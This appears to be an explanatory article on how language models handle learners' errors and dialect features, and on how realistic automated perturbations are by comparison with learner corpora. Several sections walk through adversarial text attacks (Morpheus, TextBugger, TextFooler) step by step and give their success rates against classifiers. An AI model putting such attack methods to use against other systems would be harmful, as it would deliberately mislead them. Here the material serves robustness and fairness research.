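# Testing Language Models on Non-Native and Dialectal English: How Real Variation Differs from Synthetic Adversarial Errors

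## Learner errors, dialect features and adversarial perturbations

Robustness testing measures how a language model's performance changes when the wording of the input changes but the task stays the same. One branch concerns English as second-language learners and dialect speakers write it. Researchers seldom have enough test questions from these writers, so they usually alter clean questions automatically by swapping letters, changing word endings, or having another model rewrite a question as a learner might. How well a score on the altered questions predicts the model's performance for real learners and dialect speakers depends on how closely the questions resemble their writing.

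Most of the world's English speakers use non-native or dialectal English. Ethnologue, a reference catalogue of languages, estimated that about 1.12 billion people spoke English as a second language (L2) in 2026, compared with 372 million who spoke it as their first (L1). The L2 figure is uncertain because there is no agreed standard for how much English a person must know to count as a speaker, and looser criteria put the total for both groups as high as two billion. The 372 million also include native speakers of varieties other than standard English, such as African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

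Benchmarks, the fixed question sets developers use to compare models, mostly consist of edited Standard English, usually American, so a model could do much worse on questions in learners' wording without its benchmark score changing. How much worse models do is uncertain. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos on LLM Performance*, converted MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, into simulated beginners' English for eight first languages. ChatGPT-5.2 dropped from 85.7% correct to between 68.8% and 73.7%, depending on the language. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave 34 open-weight models writing requests at graded levels of fluency. One step up a four-point scale for a single aspect of fluency, such as vocabulary, raised the quality of the response by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. This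 effect appears smaller, but the tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison. In both studies a program wrote the learner English, so neither result measures how well models respond to real learners.

### From text to tokens

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that represent a text as a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each piece of the text. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each vector with a weighted mix of others in the sequence, so the vector for "bank" is different after "river" than after "savings". From the last layer, the network computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Pretraining runs the network over an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal weights to raise the probability of the piece that did come next. BERT, a 2018 Google model that appears in many of the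 older robustness studies, was instead trained to fill in words that had been masked (hidden). Either way, the network learns English from its training text, and a form that is rare there has little influence on the weights.

A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, most of which are words or parts of words (subwords). It replaces each token with a number, which the model uses to look up a vector. Byte-pair encoding, a common method of building the vocabulary from data, starts with single symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches the size its developer chose. Frequent words therefore tend to be single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several, as *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains. A misspelling can also be a single token if it is common enough in the data, as "teh" may be.

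Most misspellings are too rare to have their own token. GPT-4o's tokenizer has one token for "doctor" but splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", so the model doesn't receive the vector for "doctor". The fragments may also have meanings unrelated to the intended word. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", which is one token, and the typo "youneg", which becomes "you" and "neg".

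A wrong word ending often works differently. Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Inflections! Improving NLP for Non-Standard Englishes with Base-Inflection Encoding*, found that BERT's tokenizer stores many inflected forms whole, "danced" and "dancing" among them. Someone who writes "she is danced" for "she is dancing" has thus exchanged one familiar token for another, and the boundaries stay where they were. The model receives a common word in an uncommon place. (An ending that makes a non-word, like "goed" for "went", would more likely split as a misspelling does.)

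Some evidence suggests that spelling errors harm models more than grammatical errors do. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters that were identical except for their tokenizers, and tested them on easy completions such as "The capital of France is". Spelling errors in English reduced the models' accuracy by 14% on average, and grammatical errors by 4%. Grammar may matter more in other tasks, because the words "capital" and "France" are enough to complete this example despite almost any grammatical mistake. Spelling errors can also do harm without splitting a word into smaller tokens. When the researchers changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, six of the fourteen models failed, although both words are single tokens.

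*Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that models generally perform better across a variety of language tasks when the tokenizer keeps every input word whole, though inputs with rare words may simply be harder. However, models can partly compensate for split words. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) cites a study by Yang and colleagues arguing that attention in the early layers reassembles whole words from their fragments.

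### Four sources of non-standard text

Here is one question from a standard reading-comprehension benchmark, with four non-standard versions. The first three are invented for illustration. The last is actual output from Morpheus, an attack described in *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020).

| Source | The question |
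|---|---|
| Standard English | When is the suspended team scheduled to return? |
| Learner error | When suspended team is scheduled to return? |
| Dialect feature (AAVE) | When the suspended team scheduled to return? |
| Typing slip | When is the suspneded team scheduled to return? |
| Perturbation by program | When are the suspended team schedule to returned? |

The learner's version lacks an article and keeps the word order of a statement. Russian and Mandarin have no articles, and neither needs to move a verb to the front to form a question, so a speaker of either might well write this. Linguists call such cases errors. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) takes from applied linguistics the distinction between an error, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and a mistake, which comes from something like tiredness or carelessness. Errors are therefore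 systematic. The same writer will probably keep dropping the article until the rule is familiar, so the mix of errors changes with proficiency as well as with first language. Where errors occur is also predictable, because an article can only go missing where English requires one. Researchers can count how often each type occurs by using learner corpora, which are collections of learners' texts, often with the errors marked.

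The missing "is" in the dialect version follows a rule of AAVE grammar, so it is not an error. AAVE speakers can leave out "is" and "are" roughly where Standard English allows a contraction. They can drop the verb from "When is the team scheduled to return?" because "When's" is possible, but they keep it in "I know where she is", where the final "is" can't be contracted. Dropping the verb is optional, but speakers know where the rule allows it. Linguists have catalogued hundreds of such features across the world's Englishes in an atlas called eWAVE.

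The term "robustness" can mislead here, because engineers define it as correct functioning in the presence of invalid inputs, and a sentence of AAVE is not an invalid input. In *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems*, Tan, Joty and colleagues (2021) prefer "reliability" because they want to challenge the habit of treating whatever lies outside the training data as noise.

A tester cannot always tell from the wording alone whether a sentence contains a learner error or a dialect feature. Russian has no present-tense "is", so a Russian-speaking beginner could write the AAVE sentence word for word, and it would then be a learner error. The difference lies in what the writer knows, which a researcher cannot recover from the text alone.

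In a typing slip, the writer knows the correct form but mistypes it, often in ways that depend on the keyboard layout. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates four types of typo: it replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds a letter, drops a letter, or swaps two adjacent letters. It swaps letters only if they are typed with different hands, like the "e" and "n" in "suspneded". It also favours longer words, and positions towards the middle or end of a word. Volunteers judged 10 of 15 English sentences with these typos natural, compared with fewer than 5 of 15 when the program ignored the keyboard layout. The tested models also coped better with the keyboard-based typos than with the less realistic ones, perhaps because their training text contains many typos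 of the same kind.

A perturbation is any change that a program makes to an input to test a model, so any patterns in the changes come from the program. Morpheus changes only the endings of nouns, verbs and adjectives, so it never drops an article or gives a question the word order of a statement. Each change is believable on its own, since learners do write "schedule" for "scheduled", and "are the team" is ordinary British usage. It is less clear that one person would make three such changes in eight words and get everything else right. Programs also leave out errors that people make. Zhao and colleagues prevented their generator from changing numbers because a wrong digit can change the answer to a question, but people in a hurry mistype digits too.

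Real prompts mix learner errors and typos, because learners also mistype. Liu and colleagues found that the combined performance loss on MMLU from simulated learner English and typos was smaller than the sum of the two separate losses.

### Searching for the worst error and drawing one at random

Some perturbation programs make their changes without regard to the model under test. An adversarial attack uses the model to choose them. Tan and colleagues define the goal of Morpheus with a formula that fits most attacks on text:

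$$x' = \underset{x_c \in C(x)}{\arg\max}\; L(y, f(x_c))$$

Here $x$ is the original question, $y$ its correct answer and $C(x)$ the set of altered versions that the rules of the attack allow. For each candidate $x_c$, the model produces an output $f(x_c)$, and the loss $L$ measures how far that output is from $y$. The attack picks the candidate with the highest loss, $x'$. Ten words with four possible forms each give about a million candidates, so attacks tend to search step by step, keeping a change if it raises the loss. This search can miss the true maximum.

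The alternative is to draw $x_c$ at random from some distribution $D$ over the altered versions, without consulting the model. If $S$ is the score for an answer (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), the two procedures estimate different quantities for each question:

$$\text{average case} = \mathbb{E}_{x_c \sim D}\,[S(y, f(x_c))] \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_{x_c \in C(x)} S(y, f(x_c))$$

The tester then averages over all questions in the benchmark. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) defines adversarial risk in the same way, as the mean over examples of the greatest loss any allowed change can cause. Under worst-case scoring, a question counts as correct only if the model answers every allowed version correctly.

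The two numbers can be far apart. Suppose a question has 50 allowed versions and the model fails on each with a probability of 5%. A writer who sends one of them gets a right answer 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, an attack that can try all 50 finds at least one failure with probability $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. The versions share most of their words, so the failures are not quite independent and the real figure would be lower, but the attack would still find a failure more often than a single writer would. Adding candidates to $C(x)$ can lower the worst-case score but never raise it, even when the additions are sentences that hardly anyone would write.

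When a learner leaves out an article, the error comes from the learner's grammar, not from a search for changes that raise the model's loss, so it exposes a weakness in the model only by chance. The model's average performance over the sentences the learner writes shows how well it serves that learner. A worst-case score shows only whether any permitted wording would make the model fail.

Adversarial search is useful for estimating a model's worst performance. In their 2021 paper, Tan and colleagues argue that people who write test cases by hand cannot guess which ones will break a large model, so hand-made tests overestimate its worst performance. A lower bound on performance is useful where a single failure is serious, and among a billion writers even rare combinations of errors will turn up. Tan and colleagues require the search to stay within one realistic kind of variation, but many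 attacks change several things at once and produce sentences that don't resemble anyone's English. Even when an attack is well constrained, passing it is more informative than failing it. A model that withstands a thorough search over word endings can probably handle wrong word endings, though not necessarily missing articles, while a model that fails the search may still work for nearly everyone who gets endings wrong.

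Drawing errors at random avoids the search but still requires choosing $D$. A program that picks among "return", "returns", "returned" and "returning" with equal probability will produce each wrong form equally often, and there is no reason to expect learners to do the same. Independent draws also spread errors evenly over the test, while real errors cluster by person. Someone whose first language has no articles may leave them out of almost every prompt. If the model handles missing articles badly, that person has the problem every day, even though it barely changes the average over all users.

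## Describing what learners and dialect speakers write

Testing with a realistic distribution of errors has to start from counts of what people write. For learners, the counts come from corpora that teachers have corrected, with each correction labelled. Dialect features have no corrections to count, so the main source is an atlas of expert judgements, which contains much less information about frequency.

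### From a corrected sentence to an error label

The National University of Singapore built one such corpus, NUCLE, from essays that undergraduates wrote for its English courses. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of Learner English* (Dahlmeier, Ng and Wu, 2013) describes how ten instructors marked 1,414 essays, about 1.2 million words in all. For each error they found, they selected the shortest stretch of text that had to change, chose one of 27 labels and typed a correction. In "Will the child blame the parents after he growing up?", for example, the correction replaces "growing" with "grows", and the label is "verb form". The corpus thus contains both the original sentence and a corrected version.

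The label depends on which correction the annotator picks. Deleting "he" would also repair the sentence ("after growing up"), and the error would then be labeled an unnecessary pronoun.

Annotators also disagree about whether a word is wrong at all. In a pilot study, pairs of instructors independently marked the same 96 essays, and Dahlmeier and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

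$$\kappa = \frac{\Pr(a) - \Pr(e)}{1 - \Pr(e)}$$

$\Pr(a)$ is the share of words on which two annotators agree, and $\Pr(e)$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Chance agreement is high here because most words are correct and even careless annotators would leave most of them alone. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. The average kappa was 0.39 for whether a word was wrong, and 0.55 for the type of error once both annotators had marked the word. In "This phenomenon opposes the real", for example, both annotators changed "real" to "reality", but only one deleted "the". The budget allowed only one annotator per essay in the final corpus, so some of the variation between essays comes from differences between annotators.

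Corpora also use different sets of error labels, which makes their counts hard to compare. *Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Felice and Briscoe, 2017) presents ERRANT, a tool that avoids this problem by assigning the labels itself. It aligns the words of a sentence with those of its correction, giving priority to matches between words with similar linguistic properties, such as the same part of speech. Wherever the two versions differ, it applies about 50 hand-written rules in a fixed order to choose the label. The table shows a simplified version of the rules for verbs, with six wrong sentences that all have the correction "He is asleep now".

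| Original | Property that decides the label | Label |
|---|---|---|
| He IS asleep now | Differs only in capital letters | Orthography |
| He iss asleep now | Not a real word | Spelling |
| He has asleep now | A different verb | Verb |
| He being asleep now | An "-ing" form or participle | Verb form |
| He was asleep now | Past tense | Verb tense |
| He are asleep now | Fails to agree with "he" | Subject-verb agreement |

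"Growing" and "grows" are both real words and forms of the same verb, and one of them ends in "-ing", so ERRANT labels the edit "verb form". It adds a prefix to show that the edit replaces a word rather than inserting or deleting one. Five researchers rated its labels for 200 edits and on average called 86% good, 10% acceptable and 4% bad. The bad labels usually arose because the software got a word's part of speech wrong, such as taking the noun "ring" for a verb. ERRANT makes the labels consistent, but it starts from human corrections, so its output still reflects disagreements about what is wrong.

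### How much of a text needs changing

The edit rate is the share of words in a text that someone would have to change to make the text standard. Náplava, Popel and colleagues calculated it for several corpora in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (2021), while building KaziText, a program that inserts errors into clean text.

| Corpus | Writers and texts | Edit rate |
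|---|---|---|
| LOCNESS | Native British and American students' essays | 4.7% |
| NUCLE | Singapore undergraduates' essays | 6.6% |
| FCE | Answers in the First Certificate in English exam | 11.5% |
| Write & Improve | Learners' texts from an online practice site | 11.7% |
| Falko-MERLIN | Learners' essays in German | 16.8% |
| AKCES-GEC | Learners' essays in Czech | 22.1% |

Native students' essays need edits too, so 4.7% is a fairer baseline for the learner corpora than zero. (Dahlmeier and colleagues give a lower figure for NUCLE, 3.8 errors per 100 words, but they count annotations, and one annotation can cover several words.)

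The survey *Grammatical Error Correction* (2022) puts NUCLE's writers at C1 and the FCE candidates at B1 to B2 on the CEFR, the European proficiency scale that runs from A (basic) to C (proficient). NUCLE's students wrote at home, where they could use a spellchecker, while the FCE candidates sat an exam. When Bryant, Felice and colleagues relabelled both corpora with ERRANT in *The BEA-2019 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*, spelling accounted for 9.6% of the edits in FCE and 0.3% in NUCLE.

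Error counts also depend on correction policy. NUCLE's instructors made the smallest change that would fix the grammar, whereas the annotators of another corpus, JFLEG, also rewrote sentences to make them fluent. *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains* (Flachs, Lacroix and colleagues, 2020) reports 1,676 errors per 10,000 words in JFLEG, more than in beginners' texts from Write & Improve, even though JFLEG's writers have mixed levels.

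Czech and German give a writer more endings to get wrong than English does, and Czech also has accent marks, so the Czech and German rates don't show that those learners know less. A tester should therefore take the edit rate from a corpus in the language of the test, preferably from writers at the right proficiency level.

### Which errors learners make

The shares below come from the ERRANT labels in the shared-task report. Most of the examples are FCE errors quoted by Berzak, Reichart and Katz (2016), in *Contrastive Analysis with Predictive Power*.

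| Error type | Example | FCE | NUCLE | Write & Improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | I went for interview | 10.9% | 16.0% | 11.3% |
| Preposition | on July | 11.2% | 7.7% | 9.8% |
| Punctuation | a missing comma | 9.7% | 5.2% | 17.2% |
| Spelling | exspensive | 9.6% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Verb tense | I hope I give you enough details | 6.0% | 7.0% | 6.1% |
| Noun number | two month ago | 3.3% | 8.1% | 4.1% |
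| Verb form | had time to played | 3.6% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Subject-verb agreement | the teachers was | 1.5% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Word order | Probably our homes will be | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Other | longer rewrites | 13.3% | 25.7% | 12.8% |

Determiners (mostly articles) and prepositions together make up between a fifth and a quarter of the edits in each corpus. The ranking of the other categories varies more between corpora, and it also depends on the labels. Under NUCLE's original labels, the largest category is wrong collocations, idioms and prepositions (15.7%), followed by redundant words (13.7%). Many of the redundant words are articles, which ERRANT counts as determiner errors.

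About 60% of the edits replace one word or phrase with another. Most of the others, roughly a third of the total, insert something the writer left out or delete something unnecessary, and a program that only substitutes words can't produce those errors. The Morpheus attack, which changes only word endings, covers even less. ERRANT's categories for wrong endings add up to between 15% and 23% of the edits, and that is an overestimate because "verb tense" also includes missing or wrong auxiliary verbs.

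#### First language

Berzak and colleagues tested whether a writer's first language changes the mix of errors. They took 1,228 FCE texts by speakers of 14 languages, set aside spelling, punctuation and most vocabulary errors, and compared the 20 most common types that remained. The relative frequency of 16 types differed significantly between first languages. Missing determiners varied the most, differing significantly in 57 of the 91 language pairs. They made up 20% of the errors studied among Japanese speakers and 12% among speakers of the other 13 languages. Japanese has no articles, and in the researchers' statistical model, the lack of articles in the first language was the strongest predictor of leaving them out in English.

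Wrong prepositions make up a smaller share of errors for Japanese speakers than for the other learners (10% against 14%), as do word-order errors (4% against 6%). Because shares add up to 100%, a surplus of one type of error makes the other types look rarer. However, the researchers found similar results when they compared languages by errors per word.

A first language can lead learners to omit an English word even when that language has an equivalent. The model linked missing pronouns, as in "because is the best conference", to languages that mark the subject on the verb. Spanish, for example, has subject pronouns, but its speakers usually don't need them because the verb's ending identifies the subject.

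The model can also estimate the mix of errors for a language when no corrected texts by its speakers are available. Berzak and colleagues left out each language in turn and predicted its error shares from its grammar. The predictions were off by 1.0 percentage points on average, compared with 1.28 when the researchers used the average of the other languages. The improvement was modest but held for all 14 languages.

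First languages probably affect the excluded errors too. *RILEC* (2026), which presents a corpus of errors caused by interference from Russian, mentions word choices based on the first language and misspellings that follow pronunciation.

#### Proficiency

Flachs and colleagues counted errors in Write & Improve separately by CEFR level, and in LOCNESS for comparison. The table gives errors per 10,000 words, counting punctuation marks as words.

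| Error type | Level A | Level B | Level C | Native students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 300 | 203 | 79 | 20 |
| Punctuation | 245 | 188 | 100 | 152 |
| Determiners | 159 | 124 | 66 | 16 |
| Prepositions | 137 | 114 | 65 | 28 |
| Spelling | 79 | 36 | 16 | 51 |
| All types | 1,561 | 1,051 | 504 | 401 |

Every type becomes rarer from A to C, but at different speeds. Verb errors fall by about three quarters and preposition errors by only about half. As a result, determiners and prepositions grow from 19% of all errors at level A to 26% at level C. (Some of the overall decline is built in, since raters presumably consider accuracy when they assign a level.)

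Advanced (level C) learners make only about a quarter more errors than the native students, but of different kinds. Half of the native students' errors are in punctuation and spelling, where the native students do worse than the learners. *Classifying Syntactic Errors in Learner Language* (2020) reports a similar difference in sentence structure, with native writers rarely making errors in the parts of speech that cause learners the most trouble. A tester therefore can't simulate an advanced learner by adding a few native-style typos or by inserting a beginner's errors less often.

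A learner's first language also continues to influence their English as they improve. Japanese speakers tend to find articles harder than past-tense endings all the way from basic to advanced exams, while Spanish speakers tend to have more trouble with the endings.

A tester who wants to describe how, say, Japanese speakers at level A write needs a corpus that records both first language and level. EFCamDat is by far the largest candidate. Its first release contained 551,036 texts by 84,864 students of an online English school. However, *BLiSS 1.0* (2025) points out that EFCamDat's levels are those of the course a student had reached, not ratings of the texts, and that it records students' nationality, which is only a rough guide to first language. ICLE, an international collection of learners' essays, records first languages, but the dataset described in CECL's *Announcing the ICLE500 Dataset*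 (2024) gives CEFR levels for only 500 of its essays. *Trans-EnV* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a system for rewriting benchmark questions, used a language model to estimate the missing levels. On a separate test set, that model chose the right one of three levels 77% of the time. *The Write & Improve Corpus 2024* records both first language and level for more than 23,000 essays, but they come from only 766 people with 22 first languages, so some combinations of language and level must have few writers.

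### Dialect features in the eWAVE atlas

eWAVE, the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English, covers 235 grammatical features in 77 varieties, including pidgins and creoles. One feature is "there's" with a plural subject, as in "there's 66 fish in the tank". Kortmann, Lunkenheimer and Ehret, in the atlas's *Introduction*, explain that experts on each variety rated every feature. An A means that the feature is pervasive or obligatory, B that it is neither pervasive nor extremely rare, C that it exists but is extremely rare, and D that it is absent.

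The atlas includes varieties such as Nigerian and Indian English, which have their own norms even though most of their speakers learn them as a second language. This makes learner errors and dialect features harder to separate. The atlas also includes Colloquial Singapore English, so some of what the instructors corrected in NUCLE may have been local grammar.

The editors summarise how common a feature is across varieties with a pervasiveness score:

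$$\text{pervasiveness} = 100 \times \frac{A + 0.6B + 0.3C}{A + B + C}$$

Here $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the numbers of varieties with each rating. The editors chose the weights only to compute an average, not as probabilities, so they don't justify inserting a B feature 60% of the time. The editors also warn that contributors drew the lines between the ratings differently, and that other weights would be just as possible.

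Even a perfectly consistent rating wouldn't show how often a feature occurs per sentence, because that depends on two quantities:

$$\text{uses per sentence} = \text{opportunities per sentence} \times \text{rate of use}$$

An eWAVE rating is at best a rough guide to how often speakers use a feature when the context allows it, and it contains no information about how often that context arises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of an AAVE speaker's sentences contain an "is" or "are" that the grammar allows the speaker to drop, and the speaker drops it 40% of the time. The verb is then missing about once in five sentences. Suppose the speaker also has an obligatory feature whose context comes up once in 50 sentences. The obligatory feature should be rated A and the missing verb perhaps B, but the missing verb is ten times as common in the text.

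To measure how often a feature occurs, a researcher must count both the places in recordings or texts where it could occur and the places where it does. Kortmann and colleagues note that such data are limited or unavailable for many of the varieties, so most ratings rest on an individual expert's judgement.

Ratings also describe a variety as a whole. The atlas has one entry for Indian English despite its regional and social variation, and some speakers may not use a feature rated A. Lee and colleagues use only A-rated features for their dialects, which avoids the rarest forms but can still combine features that no single speaker would combine. The atlas covers grammar but not spelling or vocabulary, which also vary in what people type.

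### From essays to prompts

The texts behind the learner figures differ from chatbot prompts. Every learner corpus in the *Grammatical Error Correction* survey consists of exam answers or essays except Lang-8, which comes from a website where language learners correct one another. Write & Improve is an online service, but the shared-task organisers excluded texts of fewer than 33 words, and many prompts would be shorter than that. They also kept only the final version of each text, which the writer may have revised after automatic feedback. People seldom revise a prompt that much, so the published error rates may be lower than the rates in the same learners' prompts.

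Learners' prompts may also differ from their essays in ways seen in other informal writing. Náplava and colleagues report an edit rate of 15.6% for native Czech speakers' posts in web discussions, compared with 5.8% for native students' essays. Czechs often leave out accents online, sometimes deliberately, so many of these edits don't reflect what the writer knows. In English, Flachs and colleagues counted 635 errors per 10,000 words in posts from the question site Yahoo Answers. Punctuation and spelling account for 41% of them, about twice their share in FCE. If learners' prompts differ from essays in the same way, a test with the error proportions of an essay corpus will contain too few punctuation and spelling errors. Testers with access to prompts can check this by having two people correct a sample and running ERRANT on the result.

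Error counts also miss the constructions that learners avoid. A learner who finds relative clauses difficult can write two short sentences instead and make no error. In the formula above, the low count then comes from few opportunities, not from a low error rate. A program that inserts learner errors into an existing benchmark question does not reproduce this avoidance, because it keeps the question's original structure. The result may combine a beginner's missing articles with a subordinate clause that the beginner would not have attempted.

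Error counts vary widely between writers, even in a group as uniform as NUCLE's undergraduates. Their essays have 33 errors on average, but the most common number is 15, and 32 essays have more than 100. Longer essays have more room for errors, but errors are also unevenly spread across sentences. If they fell independently at the average rate of 0.78 per sentence, about 46% of sentences would have none and 4% would have three or more. In the corpus, 58% have none and 11% have three or more. Differences in sentence length explain part of this gap, and Dahlmeier and colleagues suggest that writers repeating their own systematic errors may explain more. A program that scatters errors independently at the average rate will therefore produce too few clean sentences and too few with several errors, where a model has the least correct text to work from.

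## Checking whether an attack's output resembles human writing

Testers can compare an attack's output against the corpus counts, but researchers have seldom done so. They have more often checked whether attacked text looks natural to readers or whether its misspellings occur online. An attack can do well on both checks without producing anything like learner English.

### How TextBugger and TextFooler work

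TextBugger and TextFooler are early attacks on text classifiers, models that assign a text to a category such as "positive review" or "negative review". In the usual setting, the attacker can send texts to the classifier and see its confidence in each category, but can't inspect its weights. Both attacks start by finding the words that the classifier relies on most. They delete each word in turn and measure how far the confidence in the correct category falls:

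$$I_w = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus w})$$

Here $F_y(x)$ is the classifier's confidence in the correct category $y$ for the text $x$, and $x_{\setminus w}$ is the same text without the word $w$.

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) adds a step to save time on long documents. The attack first runs the classifier on each sentence separately and discards any sentence that the classifier labels differently from the whole document. It then starts with the sentence that the classifier labels most confidently, and creates five altered versions of the most important word in it.

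| Change | Result for "foolish" |
|---|---|
| Insert a space | f oolish |
| Delete a letter inside the word | folish |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | fooilsh |
| Replace a letter with a look-alike or a neighbouring key | fo0lish |
| Replace the word with a similar one | silly |

TextBugger keeps whichever version lowers the classifier's confidence most, then moves to the next word. It stops when the classifier's answer changes, or fails if the text differs too much from the original on an automatic measure.

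Classifiers at the time had a fixed dictionary and treated every word outside it as the same "unknown" word. The character changes exploited this weakness, which subword tokenizers have largely removed.

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, replaces whole words with synonyms. After ranking the words by importance, it skips "stop words", very common words such as "the" and "when". For each remaining word it does the following:

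1. It collects up to 50 words with similar meanings, using word vectors built for finding synonyms.
2. It keeps those with the same part of speech as the original word.
3. It tries each one in the sentence and rejects those that change the sentence's meaning too much, according to a second model that measures similarity.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the classifier's answer, it uses the one that best preserves the meaning and stops. Otherwise it uses the candidate that lowers the confidence most and goes on to the next word.

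One film review in the paper describes characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" who are "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier then labeled the review positive. Across a set of short film reviews, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words.

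These designs rule out many learner errors. TextFooler doesn't change the words on its stop word list, including articles and most prepositions, which learners often get wrong. Neither attack can leave out a word or add an unnecessary one. TextBugger's character changes never add a letter, so they can't produce a misspelling like "exspensive".

### Robustness tests in 2025 and 2026

The two attacks are now mainly of historical interest as methods, but researchers still test models on their output. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) tested compressed language models on AdvGLUE++, a set of classification tasks with inputs altered by attacks including TextBugger and TextFooler. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions in applications, cites the related AdvGLUE and PromptRobust as existing tests. Its own checks excluded many apparent attack successes because the alterations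 had changed the correct answer.

Other recent tests apply a fixed list of changes without searching for the most harmful one. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered eight standard benchmarks with typos, split and merged words, extra spaces or quotation marks, paraphrases and added personas. On the six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful word-level change lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. A language model and human annotators checked samples of the altered questions and found that 99.8% kept all the information needed to answer.

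*perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogues 68 such changes for other researchers to use. It marks a change as "in scope" if it is natural, preserves meaning and could come from a real user. That label is based on the designer's judgement, not a comparison with a corpus, and it covers replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. Tran did use a language model to judge whether the changes preserve meaning, and it found that typos, synonyms and other word-level changes did so in 74% of cases. Preserving meaning is a stricter criterion than that of Romanou and colleagues, who required only that the question keep its answer.

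*More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025) comes closer to human writing. It uses real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit histories, alongside randomly inserted punctuation and simulated keyboard errors. The Wikipedia data shows which misspellings editors make but not how often a learner would make them, and it includes no grammatical errors.

### Comparisons with human text

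The most detailed evidence on grammar comes from Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They ran TextFooler on 1,000 reviews from each of three collections of film and business reviews. On one collection they also ran GeneticAttack, which also substitutes synonyms but finds them with a genetic algorithm. LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, found more errors after the attack than before it in 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of GeneticAttack's.

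The paper's table lists seven categories of error that were at least ten times as frequent after the attack, though its text mentions six. The counts cover 3,115 pairs of reviews.

| Error | Example from an attacked review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verb form after "to" | want to knew | 2 | 123 |
| "-ing" form after a pronoun, without "is" or "are" | we wanting | 3 | 112 |
| "A" before a plural | a grates, lanky flick | 20 | 294 |
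| Inflected verb after words like "can't" | can't compares | 25 | 328 |
| Noun after a pronoun, where a verb belongs | it game like | 6 | 73 |
| No verb after a pronoun and "can" or a similar word | we can appreciative it | 4 | 46 |
| Third-person verb after "they" | they does | 7 | 78 |

Morris and colleagues describe these as errors that people rarely make, but their baseline is online reviews, most of which presumably come from fluent writers. "Want to knew" has the same form as "had time to played", a real error from the FCE corpus, and "they does" is an agreement error like "the teachers was". "We wanting" could be correct AAVE. "It game like" seems less plausible from any writer. The increase from 2 to 123 shows that attacked reviews differ from ordinary ones, but we would need to know how often learners make the same errors to tell whether attacked reviews also differ from learners'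 texts.

The grammatical errors also seem to add little to the attack's success. Morris and colleagues built a stricter version of TextFooler that requires closer synonyms and rejects any change that introduces an error LanguageTool can detect. Its success rate against BERT was 5% to 15%, depending on the dataset, compared with 85% to 95% for the original. Removing the grammar check from the strict version raised its success rate on short film reviews only from 10.6% to 11.6%, while removing the requirement for close synonyms raised it to 52.9%. TextFooler thus succeeds mostly by using poor synonyms, so a model's score against it is weak evidence about how the model handles wrong verb endings.

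Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) checked in *Perturbations in the Wild* whether people had ever written the misspellings that TextBugger produces. They generated every possible alteration of five common offensive words, and counted an altered word as human if at least 50 Reddit users had written it. Of TextBugger's 244 altered words, 126 (51.6%) met this threshold. They also altered more than 3,000 offensive words and found 7.1% of the altered words in 34 million comments on news sites.

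The word lists, the amounts of text and the criteria all differed, so the two percentages don't show that Reddit users misspell more than news commenters. Both percentages also count each distinct misspelling once, no matter how often people use it. People often misspell insults deliberately to get past a filter, so finding a misspelling on Reddit is poor evidence that it is an accident, and it doesn't show whether learners make it.

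Le and colleagues also asked people to choose between TextBugger's misspellings and ones collected from real online text, and the raters more often thought the collected ones were human. Their reasons included that "faiilure" is easier to understand than "faioure", and that "shytty" preserves the sound of the word while "shtty" does not. Learners' misspellings often follow pronunciation too, so the more human-looking text may also be more learner-like in this respect.

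#### What readers notice

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a much larger study of readers' judgements. They attacked sentiment classifiers with nine word-replacement methods, including TextFooler, and showed the results to 378 people. Each participant first saw five attacked texts mixed with five unaltered ones, all at most 50 words long. Participants judged 60.3% of the attacked texts to be computer-altered, but also 21.4% of the originals. They assigned the correct sentiment to 71.9% of the attacked texts, compared with 88.8% of the originals. For two of the attacks the figure was only 55.4%, little better than guessing, so the classifiers may have been right about many of the texts they were counted as getting wrong.

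A naturalness score also depends partly on who the raters are. Participants with professional proficiency in English identified attacked texts 64.6% of the time, while native speakers and people with limited proficiency each did so between 54% and 57% of the time.

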